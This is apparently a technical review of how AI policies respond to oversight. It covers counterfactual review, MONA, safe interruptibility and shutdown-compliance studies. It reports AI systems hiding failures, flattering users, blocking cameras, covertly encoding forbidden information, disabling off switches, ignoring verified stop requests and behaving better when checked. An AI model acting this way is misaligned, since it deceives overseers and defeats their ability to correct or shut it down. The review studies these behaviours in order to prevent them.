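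An overseer who rejected every action they didn't understand would make the policy much less useful, because people often rely on methods that work for reasons they can't explain. If the overseer instead approves an action because similar ones turned out well, they are judging results again, and the earlier results may only have looked good.

It would help to know how often a policy exploits these gaps. Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* suggests a test in which a network removes a sensitive detail from some data while trying to keep it readable to itself, and an overseer then tries to recover the detail. This would show whether training produces encodings that the policy can read and the overseer can't, but the paper only proposes the experiment and reports no results.

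### Reviewing a random sample of decisions

An agent that relies on predicted ratings must learn from some real ones, and it matters how the designer chooses them. Designers usually collect examples, train the agent and then deploy it. The situations it encounters after deployment may differ from the training examples, and the agent may behave differently when it detects the difference.

Christiano's solution is counterfactual oversight, in which any decision might become a training example:

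1. The policy chooses an action, using its prediction of what the overseer would say.
2. A random draw that the policy can't predict selects a small fraction of decisions for review.
3. The overseer studies each selected decision for as long as it takes and gives a rating.
4. The training algorithm uses these ratings to update the policy, which keeps acting throughout.

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, also on Arbital, Christiano uses a selection probability of 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000. The overseer could be a group, since there is plenty of time to deliberate. A policy that already understands people well may need few reviews, while a weaker one may need many. Christiano notes that overseers need enough cases to stay in practice, though one person could review decisions from thousands of machines.

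The guarantee comes from the random draw. Because selection doesn't depend on the situation or on what the policy did,

P(error | reviewed) = P(error | not reviewed)

The policy can't behave well only on reviewed decisions, because it can't know which ones they will be. Christiano writes in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that a learner that behaves well on the training data must also behave well on the rest. He thinks ordinary projects will rarely need such strict randomisation, but values the method as evidence that misleading patterns in the training data needn't be a fundamental obstacle.

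This guarantee covers only the average error rate, so it offers little protection against rare, very harmful errors. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 random merges and find no mistakes. We can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, since a higher rate would produce a sample with no mistakes less than 5% of the time. But a fleet could still make up to 300 errors in a million merges. If reviewers see only one merge in 100,000, collecting 10,000 reviews takes a billion merges, during which the fleet could make up to 300,000 errors. That many errors may be tolerable if each causes a second's delay, but not if each causes a fatal crash.

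The review also comes after the action, so it can't undo an error, though it can prevent the next one. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability*, the researcher Daniel Ziegler argues that a very intelligent system could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions. Such a system has to be right every time, or almost every time.

A designer can review dangerous situations more often, or rehearse them in a simulator. But a policy may be able to tell a simulator from a real road, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Christiano also suggests that in high-stakes cases the agent should sometimes consult the real overseer before acting, even when it correctly predicts the answer, so that it is more likely to ask when its prediction is wrong. None of these measures helps if the overseer approves a harmful action.

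### When the overseer is mistaken

The evaluators of the simulated robot hand rightly wanted it to grasp an object, but they falsely believed it had done so when it only seemed to. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites this case along with two in which software played the overseer. In one, the overseer couldn't tell whether the policy had reached a good or a bad target, and the policy learned to approach the bad one. In the other, a language model altered a file so that an unfinished checklist seemed complete.

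Lang and Forré propose to credit the overseer's feedback to what they believed happened. They describe behaviour as a list of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and assume that the overseer attaches a fixed value to each one:

true value = sum over features of (amount actually present × value of the feature)

feedback = sum over features of (amount the overseer believes is present × value of the feature)

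Suppose grasping a ball is worth 1 and holding the hand in front of it is worth 0. The hand stops in front of the ball, but the evaluator mistakenly believes it has grasped the ball and gives a score of 1. Ordinary training credits that score to stopping in front of the ball. An algorithm that also receives the evaluator's belief credits it to grasping, so the policy still learns the correct value of a grasp.

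Even with a perfect model of the overseer's beliefs, we may not be able to determine the overseer's values. Suppose evaluators value grasping and gentleness, but believe that every clip shows either both or neither. If they give a clip with both a score of 5, we can infer only that the two values add up to 5. They could be 3 and 2, or 5 and 0. If the evaluators also gave a score of 3 to a clip they believed showed a rough grasp, we would know that grasping is worth 3 and gentleness 2. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the overseer's beliefs across all observations span, in the linear-algebra sense, every combination of features that can occur in the environment.

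The practical obstacle is finding out what the overseer believes. Lang and Forré show that an exact model of these beliefs isn't necessary, as long as a broader model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and has no remaining ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large pretrained models. The proposal is preliminary and the paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether the method would work on real feedback.

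An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024), examines what a policy learns from ordinary RLHF when evaluators see only part of what happened. In its examples, a policy carries out tasks on a computer and the evaluator reads a log. The policy may learn to hide failures ("deceptive inflation"). It may also learn to spend effort proving its successes at the expense of the task ("overjustification").

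The same doubt about an empty log can lead a policy both to conceal failures and to waste effort documenting successes. Suppose a successful job is worth 1, a failed one −1, and leaving the job alone 0. If the evaluator thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of concealing a failure, they rate it 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so a concealed failure scores better than leaving the job alone. Now suppose the policy succeeds and can produce a detailed log that removes all doubt but reduces the outcome's value by 0.3. The detailed log earns 0.7 and an empty one earns 0.6, so training favours the detailed log, although success with an empty log is really worth 1. A more suspicious evaluator would discourage concealment but make the wasted effort more attractive.

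Language models can also learn to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true, which researchers call sycophancy. A 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one. A reward model trained on such choices will learn the same preference. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as an example of human ratings rewarding the wrong behaviour.

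OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This is the company's diagnosis rather than the result of a controlled test, since several parts of the training changed at once. Still, users who tried the model before its release had seemed to like it, and users' ratings did not reveal the problem.

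A policy can also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Lang and Forré cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models misled evaluators who had limited time or expertise to check answers and programs. The evaluators came to think the models were performing better than they were.

These mistakes don't average out the way random ones do, because training removes the errors that overseers catch and leaves the rest. Suppose a policy makes two kinds of error, each in 5% of its answers, and overseers catch 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. If training reduces each kind in proportion to how often overseers catch it, the rates fall to 0.5% and 4.5%. The total error rate halves, from 10% to 5%, but the share of errors that overseers miss rises from 50% to 82%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises this concern about AI agents that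 do alignment research, and adds that their errors may not resemble human ones. Experience with human mistakes would then be of little help to overseers in finding the agents' errors.

### Combining short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An overseer's mistakes are harder to correct when a policy can prepare for them. Reward hacking means earning a high reward for behaviour the designer wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish single-step reward hacking, such as giving a flattering reply, from multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one and neither would earn the reward alone.

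Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes the incentive to set up such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the whole return, including later rewards. MONA maximises only

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The policy can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer considers worthwhile. The overseer has to judge this without seeing the actual consequences. TAMER also ignored future scores, but its purpose was to make learning from people easier, while MONA's is to prevent tampering.

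Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning so that only the horizon differed.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Easy tests and poor programs, with high measured reward | Better programs, with lower measured reward |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries whose tone conveyed nationality | Decisions about as good as possible without nationality |
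| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | A blocked camera and two boxes in the hole | One box in the hole |

The box task shows why the horizon matters. Each box adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and the task ends when the camera sees a box go in. If the intended route delivers one box in 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera delivers two in 30, their returns are 0.90 and 1.70, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Blocking it brings no immediate reward, so under MONA the policy would take that step only if the overseer approved of it. An overseer who sees no use for the step has no reason to approve.

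In the loan task's artificial data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and both policies quickly learned to avoid the penalty. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary policy's accuracy dropped sharply but MONA's didn't. However, the monitor may not have caused the ordinary policy to hide its use of nationality. In one run the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary policy still conveyed it indirectly. The experimenters think the model tended to avoid the subject even before training.

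These small tests were designed to make the problem visible. The two language tasks had only two steps each, and in the programming task, the experimenters told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The tests show that shortening the horizon can remove an incentive to tamper, but not how often that incentive would arise in ordinary use.

MONA stops working if the overseer's approval depends on real outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished each case, and the reward for its decision served as the approval for the policy's summary. The policy learned to write summaries that steered the fixed copy towards using nationality, and the hacking returned. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn against letting the overseer try out a plan before approving it, at least where the policy could influence the trial. Christiano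 had included hindsight among the resources an overseer might use, but this result suggests that hindsight can bring back the incentive he wanted to avoid.

In practice, approval based on foresight may come from a trained model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a test of this in the box task. In the original experiments' data, a neural network given ordinary training blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of cases, while one trained with MONA and perfect approval never did and completed the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to distinguish intended behaviour from tampering. The best policy never tampered either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have had time to learn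 either behaviour, and the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

MONA gives up some performance even when the overseer's approval is good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it beforehand, so MONA would probably not have learned it. Go has an exact definition of winning, so giving up that move would have gained nothing. Where the reward is unreliable, a baffling plan might be brilliant or might only exploit a flaw in the scoring, and MONA gives up both. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' failures.

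A designer can recover some performance by letting the policy plan a few steps ahead. In the box task, a longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval, but tampering returned when the horizon was too long. Step size also matters. A step that covers the car's whole journey can contain a harmful plan, but the overseer can hardly judge what a step of a tenth of a second contributes. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

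MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its reward at once. Judging results may help here. Liang and colleagues (2025) show overseers a simulation of what happens after a user follows the advice, so that pleasant but bad advice no longer looks good. Farquhar and colleagues, who discuss this method, prefer to keep hindsight out of the approval and deal with sycophancy by helping overseers judge each reply better. That is safer for a policy that could influence the simulation or plan around it. But a chatbot giving a single piece of advice has much less to tamper with, and seeing the consequences could correct a mistake the overseer would otherwise make every time.

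## Does a policy learn to avoid being corrected?

When a supervisor takes the wheel, the takeover changes the car's next action and the reward it later receives. If takeovers tend to lower that reward, training could teach the car to prevent them.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If a trip takes as long as a round of sorting, fetching now averages only 0.5, and the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though the reward was right and the person only wanted to keep the robot dry.

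Whether a policy learns to avoid being corrected depends on how its training algorithm estimates the value of actions. Some algorithms include the effects of the overseer's interruptions in those estimates, while others learn the policy that would be best without interruptions.

### When the executed action isn't the chosen one

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the environment receives whatever action the policy picks. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function

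P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the policy is π. The next state and the reward still depend only on the current state and the executed action. Without a supervisor, P_A(a | π, s) is just π(a | s). If a supervisor turns 90% of attempted holds into yields, and the car attempts to hold with probability p, it actually holds with probability 0.1p.

P_A depends on the whole policy, so it can also describe an overseer who inspects the network before letting it act. It covers accidental changes too, such as when a damaged motor makes the wrong movement.

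Suppose the car first chooses whether to approach the merge at normal speed or speed up, and then whether to hold or yield. The task reward is flawed, giving 10 for holding and only 6 for yielding. Speeding up reduces the reward by 1 but leaves the supervisor no time to reach the wheel. At normal speed, the supervisor turns 90% of attempted holds into yields. We leave out discounting to keep the arithmetic simple.

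### Four learning rules

Direct reward maximisation looks for the policy that collects the most reward in total. Evolution strategies work this way: they try out many variations of a policy and move towards those that score well. For a single decision, the objective is

J(π) = Σₐ P_A(a | π, s) · R(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for the executed action. P_A is part of the sum, so the supervisor's habits affect which policy is best. If the car approaches normally and tries to hold, it earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 on average. If it speeds up and holds, it earns 10 − 1 = 9, so this rule favours speeding up.

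Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the best available action will follow it:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is an action in it. P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the same with or without a supervisor. After a normal approach, the best action is to hold, which is worth 10 even though the supervisor usually prevents it. Speeding up is worth only 9, so the car approaches normally and tries to hold.

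Sarsa is similar to Q-learning but uses the action that comes next instead of the best one. With a supervisor, this could mean the action the policy chose or the one that took place, so Langlois and Everitt define two versions:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the policy, π(· | s′). Empirical Sarsa draws it from the executed actions, P_A(· | π, s′). Once the policy reliably chooses the actions with the highest estimated values, the four rules give these results:

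| Learning rule | Value of a normal approach | Value of speeding up | What the car learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | 6.4 | 9 | Speed up, then hold |
| Empirical Sarsa | 6.4 | 9 | Speed up, then hold |
| Q-learning | 10 | 9 | Approach normally, then try to hold |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 9 | Approach normally, then try to hold |

A policy can avoid overrides by steering towards situations where the overseer is less likely to step in, as the car does by speeding up. It can also change its current action, for example to one that a safety filter will allow. Direct reward maximisation can favour both strategies, while empirical Sarsa can favour only the first, because it accounts for overrides of later actions but values the current action as if it will be carried out. Langlois and Everitt also found that when an overseer first checks a policy in simulation, direct reward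 maximisation can produce a policy that behaves better during the check than outside it.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa give the policy no reason to use either strategy, but they also prevent it from learning anything from the override itself. The Q-learning car will keep trying to hold, and if the supervisor leaves, it will hold at every merge. We want the warehouse robot's training to ignore overrides, because its reward was right. The car's supervisor also has to correct the reward or train the policy to copy the takeovers.

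These results assume that the reward depends only on the state and the executed action. A penalty for each takeover, as in RLIF, breaks this assumption, so even Q-learning could then favour preventing takeovers.

Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. In an example from Langlois and Everitt, stopping gives a reward of 2, while continuing gives 1 and returns to the same choice. The overseer forces a move with a reward of −2, but only if the policy is certain to continue. With γ = 0.9, continuing is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 as long as the policy might stop, so the policy should always continue. Once it does, the override reduces the value of continuing to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so stopping is better. No policy is therefore best according to the value estimates it produces, a problem that can also arise when other agents react to a policy.

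### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had already proved part of this in 2016. They treat an interruption as a temporary switch to another policy, π_INT, which might make a robot back away from a cliff. When the rule for interrupting depends only on the current state, this is a special case of P_A:

P_A(a | π, s) = θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

The agent has a built-in rule, I(s), which gives a number from 0 to 1 for whether an interruption should start in state s, for example because an operator has pressed a stop button. A second number, θ, limits how often the rule takes effect, so an interruption starts with probability θ · I(s). Neither number is the probability that a person will press the button. An algorithm is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it learns in the long run. The policy should come to act as if nobody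 will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prevent interruptions or seek them.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa doesn't. They then fixed Sarsa by drawing the next action from the policy, a rule Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa. They also proved a weaker version of the property for an agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no real computer could run the agent.

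The difference between Q-learning and Sarsa depends on whether the algorithm's objective includes the overrides. Another explanation was that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides. Langlois and Everitt also extended the results to overseers who respond to the whole policy.

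The proofs require the algorithm to store a separate value for every state and action, and to experience every action in every state infinitely often. An overseer who always prevents an action makes this impossible. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail, with θ rising towards 1 over time. In one of their schedules, the rate of random exploration and the chance that an interruption fails can both fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state. With two actions, each then takes place with probability of at least

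½ × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/(2n)

The probability is 0.5% on the hundredth visit. The probabilities fall slowly enough that their sum grows without limit, so the algorithm keeps trying both actions.

Failed interruptions may be acceptable when the only danger is that a robot gets wet, but not when an action could kill someone. If the supervisor prevents every dangerous hold, the car never experiences a collision, so its estimate for holding may stay at an arbitrary starting value. The theorem then doesn't guarantee anything about what the car would do without supervision.

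### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four rules in two small grid environments adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017). In the first, the agent must reach a goal, but an overseer may stop it permanently on the way. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button that disables the off switch.

In the other environment, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace 90% of the agent's chosen moves. Langlois and Everitt made four in five of the random moves point away from the goal, so drinking made the goal much harder to reach.

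The paper reports 15 training runs for each rule in each environment and describes the behaviour after 100 million steps. An appendix reports 10 runs of 10 million steps.

| Learning rule | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No learning rule produced good behavior in both environments. The Q-learning agent leaves the off switch alone because its value estimates ignore the chance that an overseer will replace its actions. It drinks the whisky for the same reason: the whisky also replaces its actions, but the agent's estimates assume it can still walk straight to the goal. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy account for both kinds of replacement, so they avoid the whisky but also disable the off switch.

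Virtual Sarsa was less stable than the table suggests. Individual runs moved between strategies in the off-switch environment, and its average chance of disabling the switch rose near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt think this was probably an artefact of keeping the learning rate fixed.

### Recording an override

A designer can get the right behaviour in both environments by recording the two kinds of replacement differently. When the supervisor changes a hold to a yield, the training data can record the action as "yield", which the car did, or "hold", which the policy chose. Q-learning ignores the override only if the data record the executed action.

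If the data list the chosen action, the supervisor becomes part of the environment. Q-learning then learns that trying to hold has the following effect:

P(s′ | s, hold) = 0.1 × P_S(s′ | s, hold) + 0.9 × P_S(s′ | s, yield)

where P_S gives the chance of each next state after an executed action. If the reward also comes from the executed action, holding after a normal approach is now worth 6.4 instead of 10. Speeding up is still worth 9, so the same algorithm, with the same supervisor, learns to prevent takeovers.

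The designer should record the chosen action in the whisky example, so that Q-learning learns how drinking affects later moves, but the executed action in the off-switch example. This requires the designer to know why each action changed, which may be difficult if the car's log records a supervisor's intervention and a steering fault in the same way. Langlois and Everitt also point out that a replacement can be treated as part of the environment only if it depends solely on what the policy does in the current state, which excludes an overseer who reacts to the policy's behaviour in other states.

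Recording the chosen action can also teach a policy to rely on its overseer. If the supervisor corrected every hold after a normal approach, trying to hold and choosing to yield would both earn 6, so training would not favor yielding without correction.

### Training large networks with overrides

These proofs don't cover policy gradients, which are often used to train large networks. The usual policy-gradient formula assumes that every executed action came from the policy, which isn't true when the overseer overrides one.

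Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. Software overrode the policy's choices, tending to carry out actions to which the policy gave a low probability. The evolution strategy adapted by giving the action worth −1 a probability of 0.65, and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1 and earned −0.46. REINFORCE chose the actions worth 1 and 0 almost equally often and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the overrides nor adapted to them successfully. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to later work.

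*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks to fly simulated drones past other aircraft while a supervisor sometimes took control. It used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and set the advantage to zero at every overridden step so that training wouldn't credit the policy's proposed action with the results of the supervisor's action. But the network that estimates future reward still learned from what happened, including the overrides.

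In the merging example, setting these advantages to zero wouldn't remove the incentive to prevent takeovers. Nobody overrides the car's actions during the approach, so those actions still receive credit for the rewards that follow. Speeding up leads to more reward, so the car would probably learn to do it, as it does with Empirical Sarsa. MONA would remove this incentive if the overseer didn't approve of speeding up, because speeding up lowers the immediate reward and only increases reward later.

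The drone study doesn't test this prediction. Conrad and colleagues chose the timing, length and type of each training override at random, regardless of what the policy did, so the policy couldn't make overrides less likely.

One study examined what happens after a supervisor takes over from a policy and then returns control. The policies had a memory that kept updating during the takeover, and collisions became more likely afterwards. Giving the network separate information about the takeover helped. The best design had 74% fewer collisions after takeovers than a standard network trained with the same takeovers, and it flew just as well without them. A policy that has no incentive to avoid takeovers may therefore still need training to recover from them.

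There is some evidence that policies can learn to get around an overseer. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 project by Saunders and colleagues in which a policy learned to defeat a filter trained to block its harmful actions.

### What is known about language models

Language-model agents often receive a reward for the outcome of a whole task. *RetroAgent* (2026), for example, trains a language model to plan chemical syntheses and gives a positive reward only for a complete route. Training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, but not of the text its tools returned. Suppose a designer treated an overseer's takeover like tool output, as part of the environment. A takeover that prevented the model from finishing would then lower the reward for everything the model had written before it, so training could favour avoiding takeovers. This is a theoretical prediction, and there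 is little direct evidence of whether it happens.

Most of the recent studies test models after training. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of tasks in progress and gave the models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

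Some models kept working even after confirming that the request was genuine. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the setting, the model said it was prioritising the task. In others, it called the request suspicious or gave no reason. These explanations don't establish what caused the behaviour, and the tests can't show whether overrides during training contributed to it.

Compliance alone is also a poor measure of whether a model responds properly to its overseer. In a separate test, Biyani and colleagues removed the models' way of checking whether requests were genuine, and hid stop messages in files and other data that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did.

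In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that much more evidence is needed to conclude that future systems would resist it when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The theory supports some of this caution, since reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a policy that maximises reward when an overseer can replace the policy's actions.

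Designers can also try to train a policy to have no preference about when it shuts down, so that it has no reason to give anything up to change the time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) use a reward that penalises a policy for repeatedly choosing courses of action of the same length. They also tested language models in a new setting where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training roughly halved the average probability of doing so, from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The probabilities after training are still high for a system meant to be neutral about shutdown.

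## What goes wrong when other agents respond to the policy?

Agents other than the overseer can also react to a policy. Suppose a company wants to know whether its self-driving cars should hold their place or yield at merges. Each morning, every car picks one of the two at random and does it all day. Other drivers don't know which one a car has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and the cars do better on the days they yield. The company then makes every car yield all the time. Once other drivers learn this, they push in where they used to wait, and the fleet does worse than it did during the experiment.

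*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with careful and aggressive driving. The experiment correctly measures the effect of yielding on a single day, but it can't measure the effect of other drivers expecting the car to yield. A supervisor's corrections have the same limitation, because the supervisor compares the car's options at one merge, where the other driver's expectations are already fixed.

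### Rewards that depend on the policy

In an ordinary Markov decision process, we can write the chance of each next state as P(s′ | s, a) and the reward as R(s, a, s′). A Newcomblike decision process adds the whole policy to both:

P(s′ | s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π)

Both are defined even for actions the policy never takes, so we can ask how much reward a car would get for yielding among drivers who are used to cars that never yield.

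Langlois and Everitt's modified-action process also depends on the policy, but only because the overseer can change which action the car takes. Yielding has the same consequences whether the car or the overseer chose it. In a Newcomblike process, the consequences of yielding can also depend on how often the car usually yields.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take just the opaque box or both boxes. Someone who predicts people well has already put the million in the opaque box if they expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but people who take both usually find the opaque box empty.

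Bell and colleagues turn this into a process with one state and two actions, in which the predictor knows the policy's probabilities but not which action it will draw. They note that it can serve as a simple model of a car that lets other drivers cut it off without risk, so we can use their rewards for the merge. The car gets 10 points if the other driver leaves it room. It also gets 5 points for yielding, because slowing down is safer whatever the other driver does. Drivers leave room as often as these cars usually hold, so the chance of it is p, the probability of holding. On average,

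holding earns 10p

yielding earns 5 + 10p

These rewards replace the fixed 6 and 9 from the earlier example. Yielding corresponds to taking both boxes: it is always worth 5 more, but a car known for it usually finds that nobody has left room. The policy as a whole earns

J(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Chance of holding | Holding earns | Yielding earns | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
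| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the company's experiment, p is 0.5 and the fleet averages 7.5. Yielding days average 10 and holding days average 5, so the company switches to yielding, and the fleet's average falls to 5. If it had switched to holding, which did worse in the experiment, the average would have risen to 10.

The problem arises because drivers respond to the policy rather than to the car's individual choices. Suppose they could tell what the car was about to do at each merge, perhaps from its speed, and were right 90% of the time. Holding would earn 0.9 × 10 = 9 and yielding would earn 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6, so ordinary training would teach the car to hold. Most versions of Newcomb's problem have a predictor like this, with a fixed accuracy for each choice. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov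 decision process can model these versions.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) simulates a fixed-accuracy version in which an underwater robot decides whether to repair an oil leak. Averaged over 50 runs of 10,000 steps each, Sarsa learned to repair when the predictions were accurate enough for repairing to earn a higher reward, and not to repair when they were poor. Near the break-even accuracy of 75%, it chose at random. Standard algorithms can therefore handle a predictor whose response makes the two actions' rewards differ. At the merge, drivers' expectations raise or lower both rewards together, so an algorithm can't detect the response by comparing the actions.

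### The direct part and the response term

We can see what the comparison leaves out by differentiating J. Raising p has one effect through the car's own actions and another through the other drivers:

dJ/dp = [10p − (5 + 10p)] + [p · 10 + (1 − p) · 10] = −5 + 10 = +5

The −5 is the direct part. If drivers behave as before, the car loses 5 each time it holds instead of yielding. The +10 is the response term. Drivers who expect the car to hold more often leave room more often, which benefits the car whether it holds or yields.

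Accurate feedback on single actions supplies only the direct part. Suppose the car holds with probability 0.8 and the supervisor scores every action with its exact advantage. The policy earns 9, so holding has an advantage of 8 − 9 = −1 and yielding has an advantage of 13 − 9 = +4. With the single parameter θ from earlier, the average update for a step size of 1 is

0.8 × (−1) × 0.2 + 0.2 × 4 × (−0.8) = −0.8

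The true gradient with respect to θ is 5 × p(1 − p) = 5 × 0.16 = +0.8, so the update has the right size but the wrong sign. COACH would make this update even with a perfect trainer.

If drivers adjust fully after each update, four average updates lower the chance of holding from 0.80 to 0.64, 0.36, 0.15 and then 0.09. The policy's average reward falls from 9 to 5.4. The supervisor makes no mistakes, because yielding is worth 5 more than holding at every merge.

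The supervisor might notice that merges are getting worse. As p falls from 0.8 to 0.09, the reward for a yield falls from 13 to 5.9, and the reward for a hold falls by the same amount. This drop is the only sign that other drivers are responding. But like a generous or harsh marking scale, it changes the reward for every action in a state equally, so it has no effect on the average policy-gradient update.

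Other kinds of feedback have the same gap. A supervisor who takes the wheel will yield, since that is the better action at that merge, and a policy that copies the takeover will yield too. Someone who compares two clips recorded in the same week sees other drivers with the same expectations in both, so they will prefer the clip in which the car yields.

This division of the gradient comes from applying ordinary calculus to the rewards Bell and colleagues use, and is not one of their results. Their theorems cover value-based learners such as Q-learning and Sarsa, which estimate the value of each action and choose the actions with the highest estimates. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to later work.

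### Why not treat it as a game?

Game theory can model some of these situations as Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response to it. The car company could be the leader, with the other drivers as followers.

A Newcomblike process is more general than a game because the other agents can respond in any way, rational or not. Bell and colleagues argue that this suits traffic, because most people probably don't reason rationally about rare, serious events like crashes, and they rely on a simplified picture of how a self-driving car behaves. The drawback is that someone has to specify how drivers respond, whereas in a game the responses can be predicted from what each player wants.

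The shape of the response can change which policy is best. Suppose that, compared with waiting, pushing in gains a driver 1 if the car yields and costs 4 if it holds. A driver who maximises expected gain pushes in when

(1 − p) − 4p > 0

or in other words when p is below 0.2, and otherwise leaves room. The company's best policy is then to hold slightly more than 20% of the time. Everyone still leaves room, so the policy earns almost 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 14. With the gradual response in the table, the best policy was to hold every time, and it earned only 10.

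Feedback on single actions would train the car to yield in both cases. With rational drivers, the average reward would rise from 11 to 14 as p fell from 0.8 towards 0.2, so training would seem to be working. Just below 0.2, every driver would start pushing in and the average would drop to 4. Real drivers differ in what they know and how much risk they accept, so the drop would probably be less abrupt.

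### What a learner can settle on

A policy is ratifiable if every action it might choose is a best action, given that others already expect that policy. If q_π(s, a) is the true value of an action when the agent follows π and everyone responds to π, then

π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(s, a) = max over a′ of q_π(s, a′)

Bell and colleagues call this strong ratifiability. The idea comes from the philosophical view that a decision is rational only if the acts it leads to are the best ones, given that decision. Philosophers still disagree about whether rationality requires this.

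The main theorem explains why it matters for training. It applies to a learner that meets two conditions:

- In the long run, it chooses only actions whose estimated values are the highest, or as close to the highest as we like.
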